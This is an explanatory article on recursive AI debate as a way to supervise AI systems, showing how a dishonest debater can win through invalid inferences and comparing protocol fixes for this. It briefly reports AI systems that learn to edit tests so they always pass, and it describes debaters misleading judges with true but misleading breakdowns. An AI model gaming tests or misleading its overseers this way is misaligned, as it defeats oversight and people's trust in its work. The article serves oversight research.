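# Disputing the inference or a premise in recursive AI debate

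## How recursive debate reduces an argument to one disputed statement

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, usually a human, decides which one won. In recursive debate, one debater, the defender, supports a claim with several smaller claims. The other, the challenger, picks one part of that support to dispute. The defender then supports that part in the same way, and they repeat this until the disputed statement is small enough for the judge to check directly. Whoever is right about that statement wins the whole debate.

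*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea to address a problem in training. The paper sorted tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can teach a robot to pick up a block by demonstrating it. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can judge the result. On harder tasks, the supervisor can neither do the work nor tell good work from bad, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, as might any criticism of that criticism. Debate follows this chain until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

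Such tasks already exist. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that carries out an entire research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many decisions that each have several plausible options, and it has to follow rules that are not in its instructions, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper and code directly. Mistakes in judging matter because training reinforces whatever the judge approves. For example, when coding exercises are slightly misconfigured, AI systems often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass.

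Debate is meant to supply a better reward. In the basic zero-sum game from 2018, both debaters see a question, state their answers (which may be the same), and take turns making short statements before the judge names a winner. The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, training pushes both debaters towards honest answers, and afterwards a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

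### How the rounds narrow the dispute

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program's code, written by the defender. The challenger says that one function in it returns the wrong value for a particular input. The defender traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The challenger picks out one step, a call to a library function, and denies that the library behaves that way. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can then look up the version number without understanding the pull request.

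A smaller example shows the procedure more clearly. It is adapted from *Writeup*, where Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used the original to explain the rules of debates they ran between human players at OpenAI in 2019. The defender falsely claims that there are 9 primes up to 20. There are 8: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.

To support the claim, the defender offers two subclaims: there are 5 primes up to 10, and there are 4 primes from 11 to 20. The statement they are supposed to establish is their parent claim, and the set of subclaims is a decomposition of it. Now the challenger chooses a target. There are only 4 primes up to 10, so the challenger disputes the first subclaim. It becomes the parent claim of the next round, and the defender has to find subclaims for it in turn. The debate might run like this:

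| Round | Parent claim | The defender's subclaims | The challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | 5 up to 10; 4 from 11 to 20 | 5 up to 10 |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | 3 from 1 to 5; 2 from 6 to 10 | 2 from 6 to 10 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 6 to 10 | 1 from 6 to 7; 1 from 8 to 10 | 1 from 8 to 10 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 8 to 10 | 8 is not prime; 9 is prime; 10 is not prime | 9 is prime |

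"9 is prime" is a leaf, a statement the judge decides directly, without further subclaims. Since 9 is 3 times 3, the defender loses on this statement and therefore also on the original claim about the primes up to 20.

The original count is one too high, so the defender could have moved the error by splitting the ranges differently but could not have removed it. As long as the subclaims divide the range into separate pieces and their counts add up to the parent's count, at least one piece's count must be too high. The same holds in each later round, until the defender has counted a single non-prime number as prime. An honest challenger therefore always has a false subclaim to pursue. More generally, whenever true subclaims would guarantee a true parent claim, a false parent claim must have at least one false subclaim.

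Irving and colleagues also used prime counting, on a larger scale. Their defender states the number of primes up to some enormous number and the number in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves must also be false, and the challenger says which. Each round halves the range, so about 20 rounds reduce a million numbers to one. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way and checks whether a single number is prime at the end.

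### Why one path can stand for the whole argument

The full argument forms a tree, with the original claim at the top, each claim's subclaims beneath it, and the leaves at the bottom. Li and colleagues show that checking all of it means checking *q* to the power *d* leaves, where *q* is the number of subclaims under each claim and *d* is the number of levels of decomposition. With four subclaims per claim and six levels, there are 4,096 leaves. A single recursive debate follows one path from the top to one leaf, and the judge rules on that leaf. The judge never reads the rest of the tree, and most of it is never written down.

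The judge has a reason to trust the 4,095 leaves that nobody looked at, because the challenger chose the path. Elizabeth Barnes, one of the researchers who ran the OpenAI debates, explained this to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. She described one debater as having a tree in its head, while the challenger moves through it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If the challenger wins by finding a bad leaf but ends up at a good one, that is a reason to believe the other leaves are good as well. She added that the challenger has to be playing reasonably and raising the relevant criticisms, so the judge learns little from a transcript in which the challenger overlooked the obvious objection.

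Go works in a similar way. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good, because that depends on every possible continuation. But the novice can count the score at the end, and the result of one game between two strong players is some evidence of how good their moves were.

Recursive debate can reduce an argument to one disputed statement only if the debaters stand by what they have said. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday, in which one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. If the first debater then switches to Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule would be far too strict for ordinary conversation, but it keeps the debate from branching.

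The experiment in "AI safety via debate" gives some support for this strictness. Two programs, one honest and one lying, tried to convince an image classifier that a picture showed a particular handwritten digit by revealing the picture's pixels one at a time. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When the debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy was 88.9% if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could win with any wrong digit. That 14.5-point gap is large, but the debaters made no arguments in words, so the experiment doesn't directly test subclaims.

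A theoretical result also explains much of the early interest. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as the questions get longer. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP if a single AI system gives it an answer with supporting evidence. If two perfect debaters argue in front of it, it can settle everything in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger always knows which subclaim is false, whereas a real challenger may be sure that an argument is wrong somewhere but unable to say where.

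### Recursion as a rule

The basic game does not force anyone to narrow the dispute. Debaters make whatever short statements they like, and the hope is that good players will focus on the weak point in the argument. Barnes and colleagues found that this often did not happen when people played. Debaters who understood physics argued in front of judges who did not, about problems that were short but easy to get wrong. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble in it is floating in water, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts? The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask another in return. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer.

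The team therefore made the narrowing compulsory. In each round, both debaters argue for their positions, with two to four claims each and a limit of 250 characters. Each may object to the other's argument. One of the contested objections becomes the topic of the next round, and the process stops at a fixed depth or when no contested objection remains. The judge may look back at earlier rounds to understand the final claims, but rules on who won the final round. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read and decide.

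Much research on debate doesn't use this recursive structure. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes free-text debates in which the debaters quote evidence and the judge can question them between turns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model writes a solution, then a critique of it within a word limit, and in some runs a rebuttal as well. The judge reads the whole exchange. At its best, the model trained this way answered 74.7% of new problems correctly, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when training used the true answers instead of a judge. The judge also remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer than it did without a critic.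 This is good evidence that an opponent helps a weak judge, but it doesn't show whether recursion helps, because a judge can read all of a maths solution and a short critique.

### Two arguments for nine primes

Everything said so far about following the surplus down the tree depends on the subclaims really adding up to the parent claim. Here are two arguments for the same false conclusion:

- *Argument one.* There are 5 primes up to 10 and 4 primes from 11 to 20, so there are 9 primes up to 20.
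- *Argument two.* There are 5 primes from 1 to 11 and 4 primes from 11 to 20, so there are 9 primes up to 20.

The first argument is the one from the table. Its first subclaim is false because there are 4 primes up to 10, but the addition is correct.

In the second argument, both subclaims are true. There are five primes from 1 to 11 (2, 3, 5, 7 and 11) and four from 11 to 20 (11, 13, 17 and 19). These add up to nine, but the conclusion is false because 11 is in both ranges and is counted twice. The error is in the inference step, the move from the subclaims taken together to the parent claim. An invalid decomposition is one that, like this one, would fail to establish its parent claim even if every subclaim were true.

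In *Debate update*, a follow-up to the OpenAI experiments, Barnes and Christiano draw the same distinction for argument trees in general. A tree has a flaw if some node has a bad answer or does not follow from the nodes beneath it.

If the challenger may only dispute subclaims, the defender wins with argument two even though its top claim is false. When the challenger picks "5 primes from 1 to 11", the defender lists them, and the judge finds the defender right about whichever number the challenger disputes. The challenger also loses if it picks the other subclaim. Everything the defender says below the top claim is true, so a challenger who searches for a bad leaf, as in Barnes's picture, cannot find one, however capable it is.

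Checking the arithmetic would not help the judge either, since 5 + 4 does equal 9. The prime-counting debate of 2018 avoids this problem because its rules require every range to be split at its midpoint into two halves that do not overlap. No such rule is available in ordinary-language debates, so the defender decides how to break up the question.

Human debaters quickly found this weakness. Barnes and colleagues report that the dishonest debater often broke a physics problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. The honest debater could see the mistake but had no good way to challenge it, because Barnes and Christiano at first required the next round to be about one of the claims, and every claim was true.

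## How protocols make the inference open to dispute

The double-counted prime is an example of a general trick. If the challenger may dispute only subclaims, the defender can win with any false claim by making one bad inference at the top of the argument and arguing honestly from then on.

The subclaims don't even have to be relevant. Anyone who read the whole argument "2 is prime, and 3 is prime, so there are 9 primes up to 20" would reject it. But the judge rules only on the leaf, so the debater making this argument wins because both subclaims are true. Under such a rule, a debater can win whether or not the original claim is true.

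The defender can also make the invalid inference at a lower level. Suppose it first claims that there are 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20, which add up to 9. The challenger correctly picks "5 primes up to 10". The defender now says that there are 3 primes from 1 to 5 and 2 from 5 to 10. Both statements are true because 5 is counted in both ranges, so the challenger has no false statement left to pursue.

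In the OpenAI debates of 2019, dishonest debaters did the same thing with breakdowns that looked reasonable. Barnes and colleagues noticed that a debater could gain control of how a question was approached. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack the dishonest debater's compelling case than when the honest debater built its own argument. Barnes and Christiano later listed this problem as "misleading implications".

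The rule that forced debaters to narrow the dispute helped create the gap. In an unstructured debate, the honest debater can at least say a number appears in both ranges.

### Adding the implication claim

The repair is to add an implication claim to the list of subclaims. For a parent claim *P* with subclaims *C₁* to *Cₙ*, the implication claim *I* is that if *C₁* to *Cₙ* are all true, then *P* is true. The challenger may now dispute *I* or any of the subclaims.

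If *P* is false, at least one of the claims *C₁* to *Cₙ* and *I* must be false. *I* is the claim that *P* is true whenever *C₁* to *Cₙ* are, so if all of these claims were true, *P* would be true too.

The same reasoning works one level down. An honest challenger picks a false statement, which becomes the next parent claim. The defender has to support it with new subclaims and a new implication claim, at least one of which is false because the parent is false. So however the defender breaks up its claims, a path of false statements leads from the top claim to a leaf. The path may pass through an implication claim at any point, since the defender has to support *I* in the same way as any other statement.

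Consider the argument that there are 5 primes from 1 to 11 and 4 from 11 to 20, so there are 9 up to 20. Its implication claim is false because the conditions are true and the conclusion is false, so the challenger disputes it. The defender might support it with three subclaims: the two ranges cover every number from 1 to 20, no number is in both ranges, and 5 + 4 = 9. The judge can see that the second subclaim is false because 11 is in both ranges. If the defender leaves that subclaim out, the new implication claim is false instead, because the two counts don't establish the total when the ranges might overlap.

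The proof works for any statement *I* that is never true when all the subclaims are true and the parent claim is false. "The subclaims prove the parent claim" meets this condition, but "The subclaims make the parent claim likely" does not, because a likely claim can still be false.

The proof shows that a false statement exists, but not that the challenger can find it. Barnes and Christiano give an example from formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks some statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false, the implication if *A* is true and *A* itself otherwise. A challenger who knows this may still have to guess which one is false.

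A challenger who guesses is much less likely to succeed as the debate gets longer. Suppose each claim has four subclaims and an implication claim under it, and exactly one of these five is false whenever the parent is false. With six levels, a challenger who picks at random reaches a false leaf about once in 15,625 debates. After a single wrong choice, the defender has a true claim to defend and wins by defending it honestly.

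The proof also doesn't establish whether the judge will rule correctly, since a false leaf helps only if the judge can see that it is false. The proof assumes, too, that each statement keeps the same meaning throughout the debate. Cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the other debater, is meant to enforce this.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that an honest defender of a true claim wins. At every level, the defender needs true subclaims that establish their parent claim, ending in leaves the judge can confirm. An honest defender may lose if they cannot break the only good argument for the claim into such subclaims.

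### Objecting to the structure of an argument

The rules that Barnes and colleagues published in 2020 let a debater object either to a particular claim or to the "overall structure" of the other debater's argument. The rules don't list the implication separately.

In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it, and they write at the same time. A debater's new objections must fit into 250 characters in total. If the other debater concedes an objection, it becomes part of that debater's argument. If the next round is about a contested objection, the debater who raised it must argue for it.

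At the end, the judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. Under the instructions, the judge assumes that exactly one debater is trying to be as helpful as possible and to make true claims. Barnes and colleagues wanted the judge to look for evidence that a debater had lied or misled, because weighing the overall strength of two arguments can be much harder.

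In Barnes and colleagues' prime-counting example, the dishonest debater supports the claim that there are "5 primes up to 10" partly by claiming that there are 2 primes "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks what "between" means, and the dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater objects that the subclaim is false. They add that if the dishonest debater had chosen a different definition, the honest debater would have made a structural objection, arguing that the subclaims did not imply the parent claim.

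They also made the format symmetrical, partly because of the trouble with misleading frameworks. Each debater has to build an argument and can attack the other's. The honest debater can therefore present its own breakdown of the problem alongside the misleading one, instead of arguing only within its opponent's framework.

In principle, whenever every subclaim is true and the parent claim is false, the honest debater can truthfully raise a structural objection that the subclaims don't establish the parent. But the debate also has to move on to that objection, and the rules don't say how to choose when several objections are contested. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose, to test the protocol under bad conditions. This makes it risky to raise a sound structural objection alongside a weak complaint about one of the claims, because the dishonest debater can contest both and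 take the debate into the weak one.

The character limit is another difficulty. Explaining why a framework is misleading usually takes more words than saying that a number is wrong, and the structural objection has to fit in the same 250 characters as every other objection. The defender also never has to state its inference exactly, so the honest debater may have to work it out before attacking it.

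### Listing the implication as a statement

In the most literal version of the repair, the defender must write out the implication claim every time. This version is easiest to describe for an idealised debate with a human judge and two debaters who are as capable as possible.

The defender answers a question and explains the answer with a list of statements. The last one says that the others together imply the answer. The challenger picks any statement on the list, including the last. The defender then either explains that statement with a new list, which ends with its own implication claim, or stops the debate. The debate has to stop after a finite number of steps. The judge then tries to verify the statement the challenger picked most recently. The defender wins if the judge succeeds, and the challenger wins if the judge finds the statement false or isn't sure.

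Only the defender builds an argument here, and the burden of proof stays with it. The challenger always chooses where to go next, so a dishonest defender cannot steer the debate away from a bad inference. The judge has to verify only the final statement but may need to look back to find what its terms mean. In a mathematical proof, for instance, the last line might contain a symbol that the defender defined two levels up.

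One could instead leave the list of subclaims alone and give the challenger a special move for denying that the conclusion follows. But there is no sharp line between implications and other statements. For example, "there are infinitely many primes" sounds like a plain fact, but it follows from the axioms of set theory, so one could describe a whole debate about it as a debate about implications. One step in the usual proof is that, given any finite set of primes, one can construct a prime outside the set. This also sounds like a fact, but it is also a statement about what follows from what. Debaters can dispute both kinds of statement and argue about them further, so it makes sense to have the same rules for both. A special move would need extra rules for how the defender should reply and what the next round would be about.

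A debate about a perpetual motion machine shows how this works outside mathematics. An inventor brings a company a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. The boss, who is the judge, is inclined to believe it. An employee knows that such machines are impossible, but the boss doesn't know why or even recognise the term. The employee, as defender, claims that the box cannot produce an infinite amount of electricity, and gives four statements:

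1. Nothing can create or destroy energy, which only changes from one form to another.
2. Electricity is one of the forms that energy takes.
3. The box has no infinite source of energy.
4. Statements 1, 2 and 3 together imply that the box cannot produce an infinite amount of electricity.

The inventor may dispute any of the four, and the debate continues on that statement alone. If he disputes the first, the employee can support it by saying that scientists have tested the principle many times, that the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it, that scientists overwhelmingly accept it, and that there are good theoretical reasons for it. The employee then adds that these statements make it reasonable to be very confident in the principle. This last statement is the new round's implication claim, expressed in terms of confidence instead of certainty.

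If the inventor disputes the fourth statement, he has to accept the other three for that round and explain how the box could still run forever. That looks impossible with the present wording. But suppose the third statement said only that the box contains a finite amount of energy. Then the inventor could answer that a cable might bring in more from outside, which the list would no longer rule out. The revised statement could be true and the fourth still false. A small change in wording can move the fault from a premise to the inference, so the challenger needs to be able to dispute either.

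The inventor's own case, by contrast, has a true premise and a false inference. He plugs something into the box, the boss sees that it works, and the inventor concludes that the box will produce electricity forever. The employee would lose by disputing the premise that the box is producing some electricity. If only premises could be disputed, the inventor could win by hiding a charged battery in the box. The false statement is the implication claim that a box producing some electricity now will produce it forever.

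The boss can judge either debate without learning why perpetual motion is impossible, but still has to understand the statement the debate ends on. If the employee cannot make the boss understand what "energy" means, listing the implication won't help. A supporter of debate can reply that the debaters have plenty of opportunity to explain, and that developers should avoid large gaps in ability between debaters and judges. Whether that reply holds depends on how well real judges cope with unfamiliar concepts, which cannot be deduced from the logic of the protocol.

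### Asking which answer is better

Barnes and Christiano describe another repair in their 2020 update. By then, their debaters answered questions, and the judge decided which of two answers was better. Their earlier debates were about whether claims were true or false, which is an awkward standard for some sentences, such as "The King of France is bald" when there is no king of France.

In each round, both debaters offer several subquestions with answers, and either may propose a different answer to one of the other's subquestions. Each argument also includes what Barnes and Christiano call the "meta-debate" question: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer to the parent question is better? An honest debater who agrees with everything its opponent has said can choose this question for the next round and argue that the implication is misleading.

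One of their argument trees is about a physics problem to which the dishonest answer is "It speeds up". The dishonest debater answers "yes" to two subquestions, and together these answers are supposed to imply that "It speeds up" is the best answer. If the honest debater also thinks that both should be "yes", it has no subanswer to attack, but it can still use the meta-debate question to argue that those answers don't support "It speeds up".

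At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If only one is willing, it chooses. If both are, one of them gets the choice at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. The judge then decides which answer is better in the last round. If chance alone decided who chose the next topic, a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time its turn came, and the debate might never reach anything the judge understood. Under this rule, an honest debater who wants the next round to examine a misleading inference has to be willing to give up some of its score, and even then may not get to choose.

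The meta-debate question is looser than an implication claim, and this weakens the guarantee. Suppose the parent question is whether 91 is prime. The dishonest debater says yes, and supports this by correctly answering three subquestions, which establish that 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Of the 26 whole numbers up to 100 that pass these tests, 22 are prime, so "yes" is the better answer given only these answers. But 91 is 7 times 13, so the answer to the parent question is wrong even though the answer to the meta-debate question is reasonable.

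A strict implication claim would catch this, because "91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it must be prime" is a bad inference. With the meta-debate question, the honest debater has to supply the missing fact, such as by asking whether 91 is divisible by 7 and answering yes. "No" then becomes the better answer. This works if the honest debater knows that 7 divides 91. If it knows only that 91 is not prime, it may have trouble showing the judge why the evidence presented is misleading. But asking which answer is better suits the many good arguments that strict implication does not, because they make their conclusion likely without guaranteeing it.

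### Agreeing on a rule in advance

The debaters can also settle the inference before they start. In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, everyone first agrees on a simple rule, called a one-step aggregator, that computes the answer to a parent claim from the answers to its subclaims. The simplest example is AND, which makes the parent true exactly when every subclaim is true. Another is a majority vote. For example, a statistical assumption might count as justified if most of the published papers in a field support it. Each subclaim is then that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption, and the parent claim is true if most of the subclaims are true.

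The defender first answers yes or no to the original claim, then breaks it into subclaims and answers yes or no to each one. A rule computes an answer to the parent claim from the defender's answers to the subclaims, and if the result differs from the defender's own answer to the parent, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger selects a subclaim and they repeat the procedure on it. After a fixed number of levels, a human judges the one subclaim they have reached. The challenger never argues about whether the subclaims establish the parent claim.

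Li and colleagues prove that if the defender is wrong about the parent, at least one of its answers to the subclaims is also wrong, so there is still an error for the challenger to find. Suppose that the defender is wrong about the parent but right about all the subclaims. A sound rule gives the right answer to the parent when it receives the right answers to the subclaims, and the defender's answer has to match the rule's. The defender would then be right about the parent, which is a contradiction. This is the same proof as before, with the soundness of the rule in place of the implication claim.

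However, AND is not a sound rule for every decomposition. The subclaims "5 primes from 1 to 11" and "4 primes from 11 to 20" are both true, so AND returns "true" for the false claim that there are 9 primes up to 20, even though 11 has been counted twice. Li and colleagues therefore require the rule to accept only decompositions in which the right subanswers lead to the right answer for the parent. A debater who proposes a decomposition that the rule rejects loses immediately.

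So someone still has to check the inference by making sure that the rule accepts only valid decompositions, and neither debater can argue about that during the debate. Li and colleagues require this property to be easy for people to verify. They let the rule reject correct decompositions that are hard to verify, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

This requirement is reasonable when it is easy to see how the parts fit together, as when checking that two ranges of numbers don't overlap. It seems much less safe for the physics problems at OpenAI, where a misleading breakdown could look sensible to a judge and the honest debater was the one who saw what was wrong with it. A lenient rule would probably accept some of those breakdowns, while a strict one would reject them but might also reject honest arguments about the same problems.

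Irving and colleagues described a related difficulty in 2018. Many judgments combine several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. They suggested that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They thought this works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the considerations, but might not give the right result in general. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, also relies on a fixed way of combining the parts.

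### The double-counted prime under each set of rules

The four approaches treat the same error quite differently. The table shows what a challenger could do under each one when the defender has counted the prime 11 in both of its ranges.

| Approach | How the challenger can raise the error | Who chooses the next topic | What the judge decides at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural objection | Object that the ranges overlap, so their counts don't establish a total of 9 | The rules leave this open; the OpenAI team let the malicious debater choose | Whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it |
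| Listed implication | Dispute the statement that the two counts imply a total of 9 | The challenger | Whether the last statement can pass as verified |
| Meta-debate question | Argue that, given the two counts, 8 is a better answer than 9 | A debater who is willing to pay, with a random choice if both are | Which answer to the last question is better |
| Fixed rule | No way to raise it; the rule has to reject the overlapping ranges | The challenger, but only among the subclaims | Whether the defender's answer to the last subclaim is right |

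A fixed rule works only against errors its designer anticipated. In the other three approaches, a challenger who notices the overlap can explain it to the judge, even if nobody thought of it beforehand.

### The 2018 proposal and recent protocols

Some of Irving and colleagues' 2018 examples use a fixed procedure, such as the halving of ranges in their prime-counting debate, and none adds a separate implication claim to the arguments. The same halving works for a claim about the state of a computer simulation after a huge number of steps, and it ends with a disagreement about a single step. The debaters never dispute how the halves fit together, but the judge still has to make a small inference at the end by deciding whether the simulation's rules lead from one state to the next.

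Their closest example to an inference dispute is a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The challenger says the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. The defender replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue in this way until they reach an inference the judge can check.

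In Irving and colleagues' illustration, the last dispute involves four statements about functors, a kind of mapping in abstract mathematics. The debaters agree that a certain functor is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful" functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. The challenger denies the fourth statement, that the original functor is unique. A judge with some basic mathematics can see that the fourth statement follows from the other three without knowing what the terms mean.

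A challenger that names the first mistaken line of a proof accepts the premises and denies the conclusion. This amounts to an inference dispute, even though nobody has written an implication claim. The challenger can't then reject the premises one after another, because it has committed itself to every line before the mistake. This works well for a proof that already exists as a numbered sequence of lines. In a recursive debate, most of the argument doesn't exist yet, so the challenger usually can't name the first bad line.

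Irving and colleagues also compare debate with amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a question into subquestions and an AI system answers them. A component called the Checker then uses the subquestions and their answers to answer the original question. The Checker learns to do this from people, and Irving and colleagues liken its role to that of the judge in debate. Amplification therefore makes the inference from the subanswers to the final answer a separate step, but no opponent disputes the Checker's inference.

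Several protocols from 2026 also direct the dispute at something other than the inference. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the challenger's only objection to a decomposition as a whole is that errors in too few of the subanswers could overturn the parent answer. A calculation settles this objection, and a defender who fails the test loses. The test measures how fragile the argument is, but it assumes that the rule combines the subanswers correctly.

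*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a protocol for claims about computer programs that make random choices. The defender claims that a program gives a particular output with a probability of at least two-thirds. The defender then goes through a run of the program one bit at a time, stating the probability of the next bit. If the challenger accepts the stated probability, the protocol draws the next bit at random. The challenger can instead stop the debate and say that the probability is inaccurate, and the judge's ruling on that one disagreement then decides the debate. If the challenger never stops the debate, the defender wins. The disputes are about individual steps in the program's run, and the program determines how those steps lead to an output.

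The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) use a simpler format. One model proposes an answer, and a critic decides whether to agree. A critic that disagrees can presumably attack a bad inference as easily as a false statement, since the dispute is about the whole answer and no rule requires the next round to be about one of its premises.

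## Which target an honest challenger should choose

A challenger that can dispute either a subclaim or the inference has to work out which dispute it can win. The choice is easy in the double-counted prime example, because both subclaims are true and only the inference is bad. But some arguments have several faults, and others have a fault but still reach a true conclusion. In those cases, what the challenger should do depends on what the defender means by saying that the subclaims "imply" the parent claim.

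### Two meanings of "imply"

On the material reading, the implication claim is false only when every subclaim is true and the parent claim is false. Formal logic usually treats "if ... then" this way, regardless of whether the subclaims have anything to do with the parent. For example, "If 9 is prime, then there are 50 primes up to 20" is true because 9 isn't prime, and "If 2 is prime, then there are 8 primes up to 20" is true because there are 8.

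On the derivability reading, the implication claim is true only if one can derive the parent from the stated subclaims using background rules everyone has accepted. For prime counts, the rules might be ordinary addition, plus the rule that the counts for two ranges add up to the total as long as the ranges share no prime and leave none out. Anyone may also read off where a range begins and ends. The rules must exclude facts about which numbers are prime, because with all of arithmetic available, a defender could derive "there are 8 primes up to 20" without any subclaims.

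A more familiar definition is that the subclaims imply the parent if they could not all be true while the parent is false. This makes sense for claims about shops or engines, which could have turned out otherwise, but arithmetic could not have. There are 8 primes up to 20 in every possible situation, so any subclaims would imply that count, and a wrong count, being impossible, would imply everything. For prime counts, the definition therefore gives the same verdicts as the material reading.

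Barnes and Christiano use the material reading in their example about defending a false claim *F*. They count "*A* implies *F*" as true whenever *A* is false, whatever *A* is about.

The proof that a false parent claim always has a false statement beneath it holds under both readings, as long as the background rules never derive a falsehood from truths. The readings differ in which disputes the challenger can win.

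### Five arguments about primes

In the table, every range includes both of its end points, and "the inference" stands for the implication claim.

| The defender's argument | What is wrong with it | Where the challenger wins on the material reading | Where it wins on the derivability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from 1 to 11, 4 from 11 to 20, so 9 up to 20 | Both ranges contain 11 | The inference | The inference |
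| 5 up to 10, 4 from 11 to 20, so 9 up to 20 | There are only 4 up to 10 | "5 up to 10" | "5 up to 10" |
| 4 up to 10, 6 from 11 to 20, so 9 up to 20 | There are only 4 from 11 to 20, and 4 + 6 is 10 | "6 from 11 to 20" | "6 from 11 to 20" or the inference |
| 5 from 1 to 11, 3 from 13 to 20, so 8 up to 20 | Neither range contains 12 | Nowhere | The inference |
| 5 up to 10, 3 from 11 to 20, so 8 up to 20 | There are 4 in each range, and the errors cancel out | Either subclaim | Either subclaim |

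The defender loses with the last argument even though the conclusion is true. This is the defender's fault, since it could have said 4 and 4. Debate tests the defender's argument for a claim, so an honest defender needs true subclaims as well as a true conclusion.

The readings disagree about two of the arguments. Adding 4 and 6 to get 9 is an obvious mistake, but on the material reading, a challenger who disputes that step loses. The implication claim is true because one of the subclaims is false. To win, the challenger has to dispute that subclaim, "6 from 11 to 20".

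The argument that leaves out 12 reaches the right total only because 12 happens not to be prime. On the material reading, its implication claim is true, and an honest challenger has nothing to dispute. On the derivability reading, the rule for adding ranges doesn't apply, because nobody has said that 12 can be ignored. The challenger can therefore win against a true claim, even though every subclaim offered for it is true.

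On the material reading, the implication claim and a subclaim are never both false. A challenger should therefore look for a false subclaim and dispute the inference only when there isn't one. This rule is simple but hard to follow, because the challenger has to know that every subclaim is true before it can safely dispute the inference. Suppose it can add but is bad at recognising primes. It knows that "4 and 6, so 9" is a bad argument, but not whether to dispute the inference or a subclaim. On the derivability reading, it can dispute the inference and win without checking whether any number is prime.

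### Missing premises

Many bad inferences are just incomplete. Philosophers call an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme. *Enthymemes* (2006) quotes an encyclopedia definition covering any argument that is invalid if taken literally but becomes valid once the reader supplies premises that seemed too obvious to state.

The argument with overlapping ranges and the one whose ranges leave a gap each become valid with one extra premise, which turns a dispute over the inference into a dispute over that premise. The argument that double-counts 11 needs the premise "no prime lies in both ranges", which is false, so the challenger disputes it. The argument that skips 12 needs the premise "12 is not prime", which is true, so the challenger has nothing left to dispute.

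If a claim is false and its subclaims are true, the defender can't add a true premise that makes the step valid, because the claim would then be true. So whatever the defender adds to the double-counted argument, either the step stays invalid or the addition contains a falsehood. If the subclaims and the parent claim are all true, a true repair always exists, though the defender may not be able to find one that helps the judge.

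The defender can always repair an argument by adding a conditional that links its premises to its conclusion, here "if there are 5 primes from 1 to 11 and 4 from 11 to 20, then there are 9 up to 20", but this is almost never useful. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier calls this kind of statement an "associated conditional". She points out that every argument depends on one and that adding it makes any argument valid. But it is no easier to assess than the original argument, and she would never count it as a missing premise.

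The implication claim in recursive debate is exactly this conditional, at least on the material reading. Govier's objection is about readers who want to fill out and criticise someone else's argument, and the conditional adds nothing for them. But it is still useful in a debate, where its only purpose is to give the challenger a statement to dispute.

Stating the inference as a separate claim raises an old puzzle from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts *A*, *B* and "if *A* and *B*, then *Z*", but won't accept *Z* until Achilles adds a premise saying that *Z* follows from those three. Then it wants another saying that *Z* follows from those four, and so on. A challenger could do the same by accepting every subclaim and the implication claim but refusing the parent. The rules have to forbid this. As Govier concludes from the dialogue, people must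 at some point use a rule of inference without writing it down as a premise. Here, that rule is that a debater who accepts every subclaim and the implication claim has accepted the parent.

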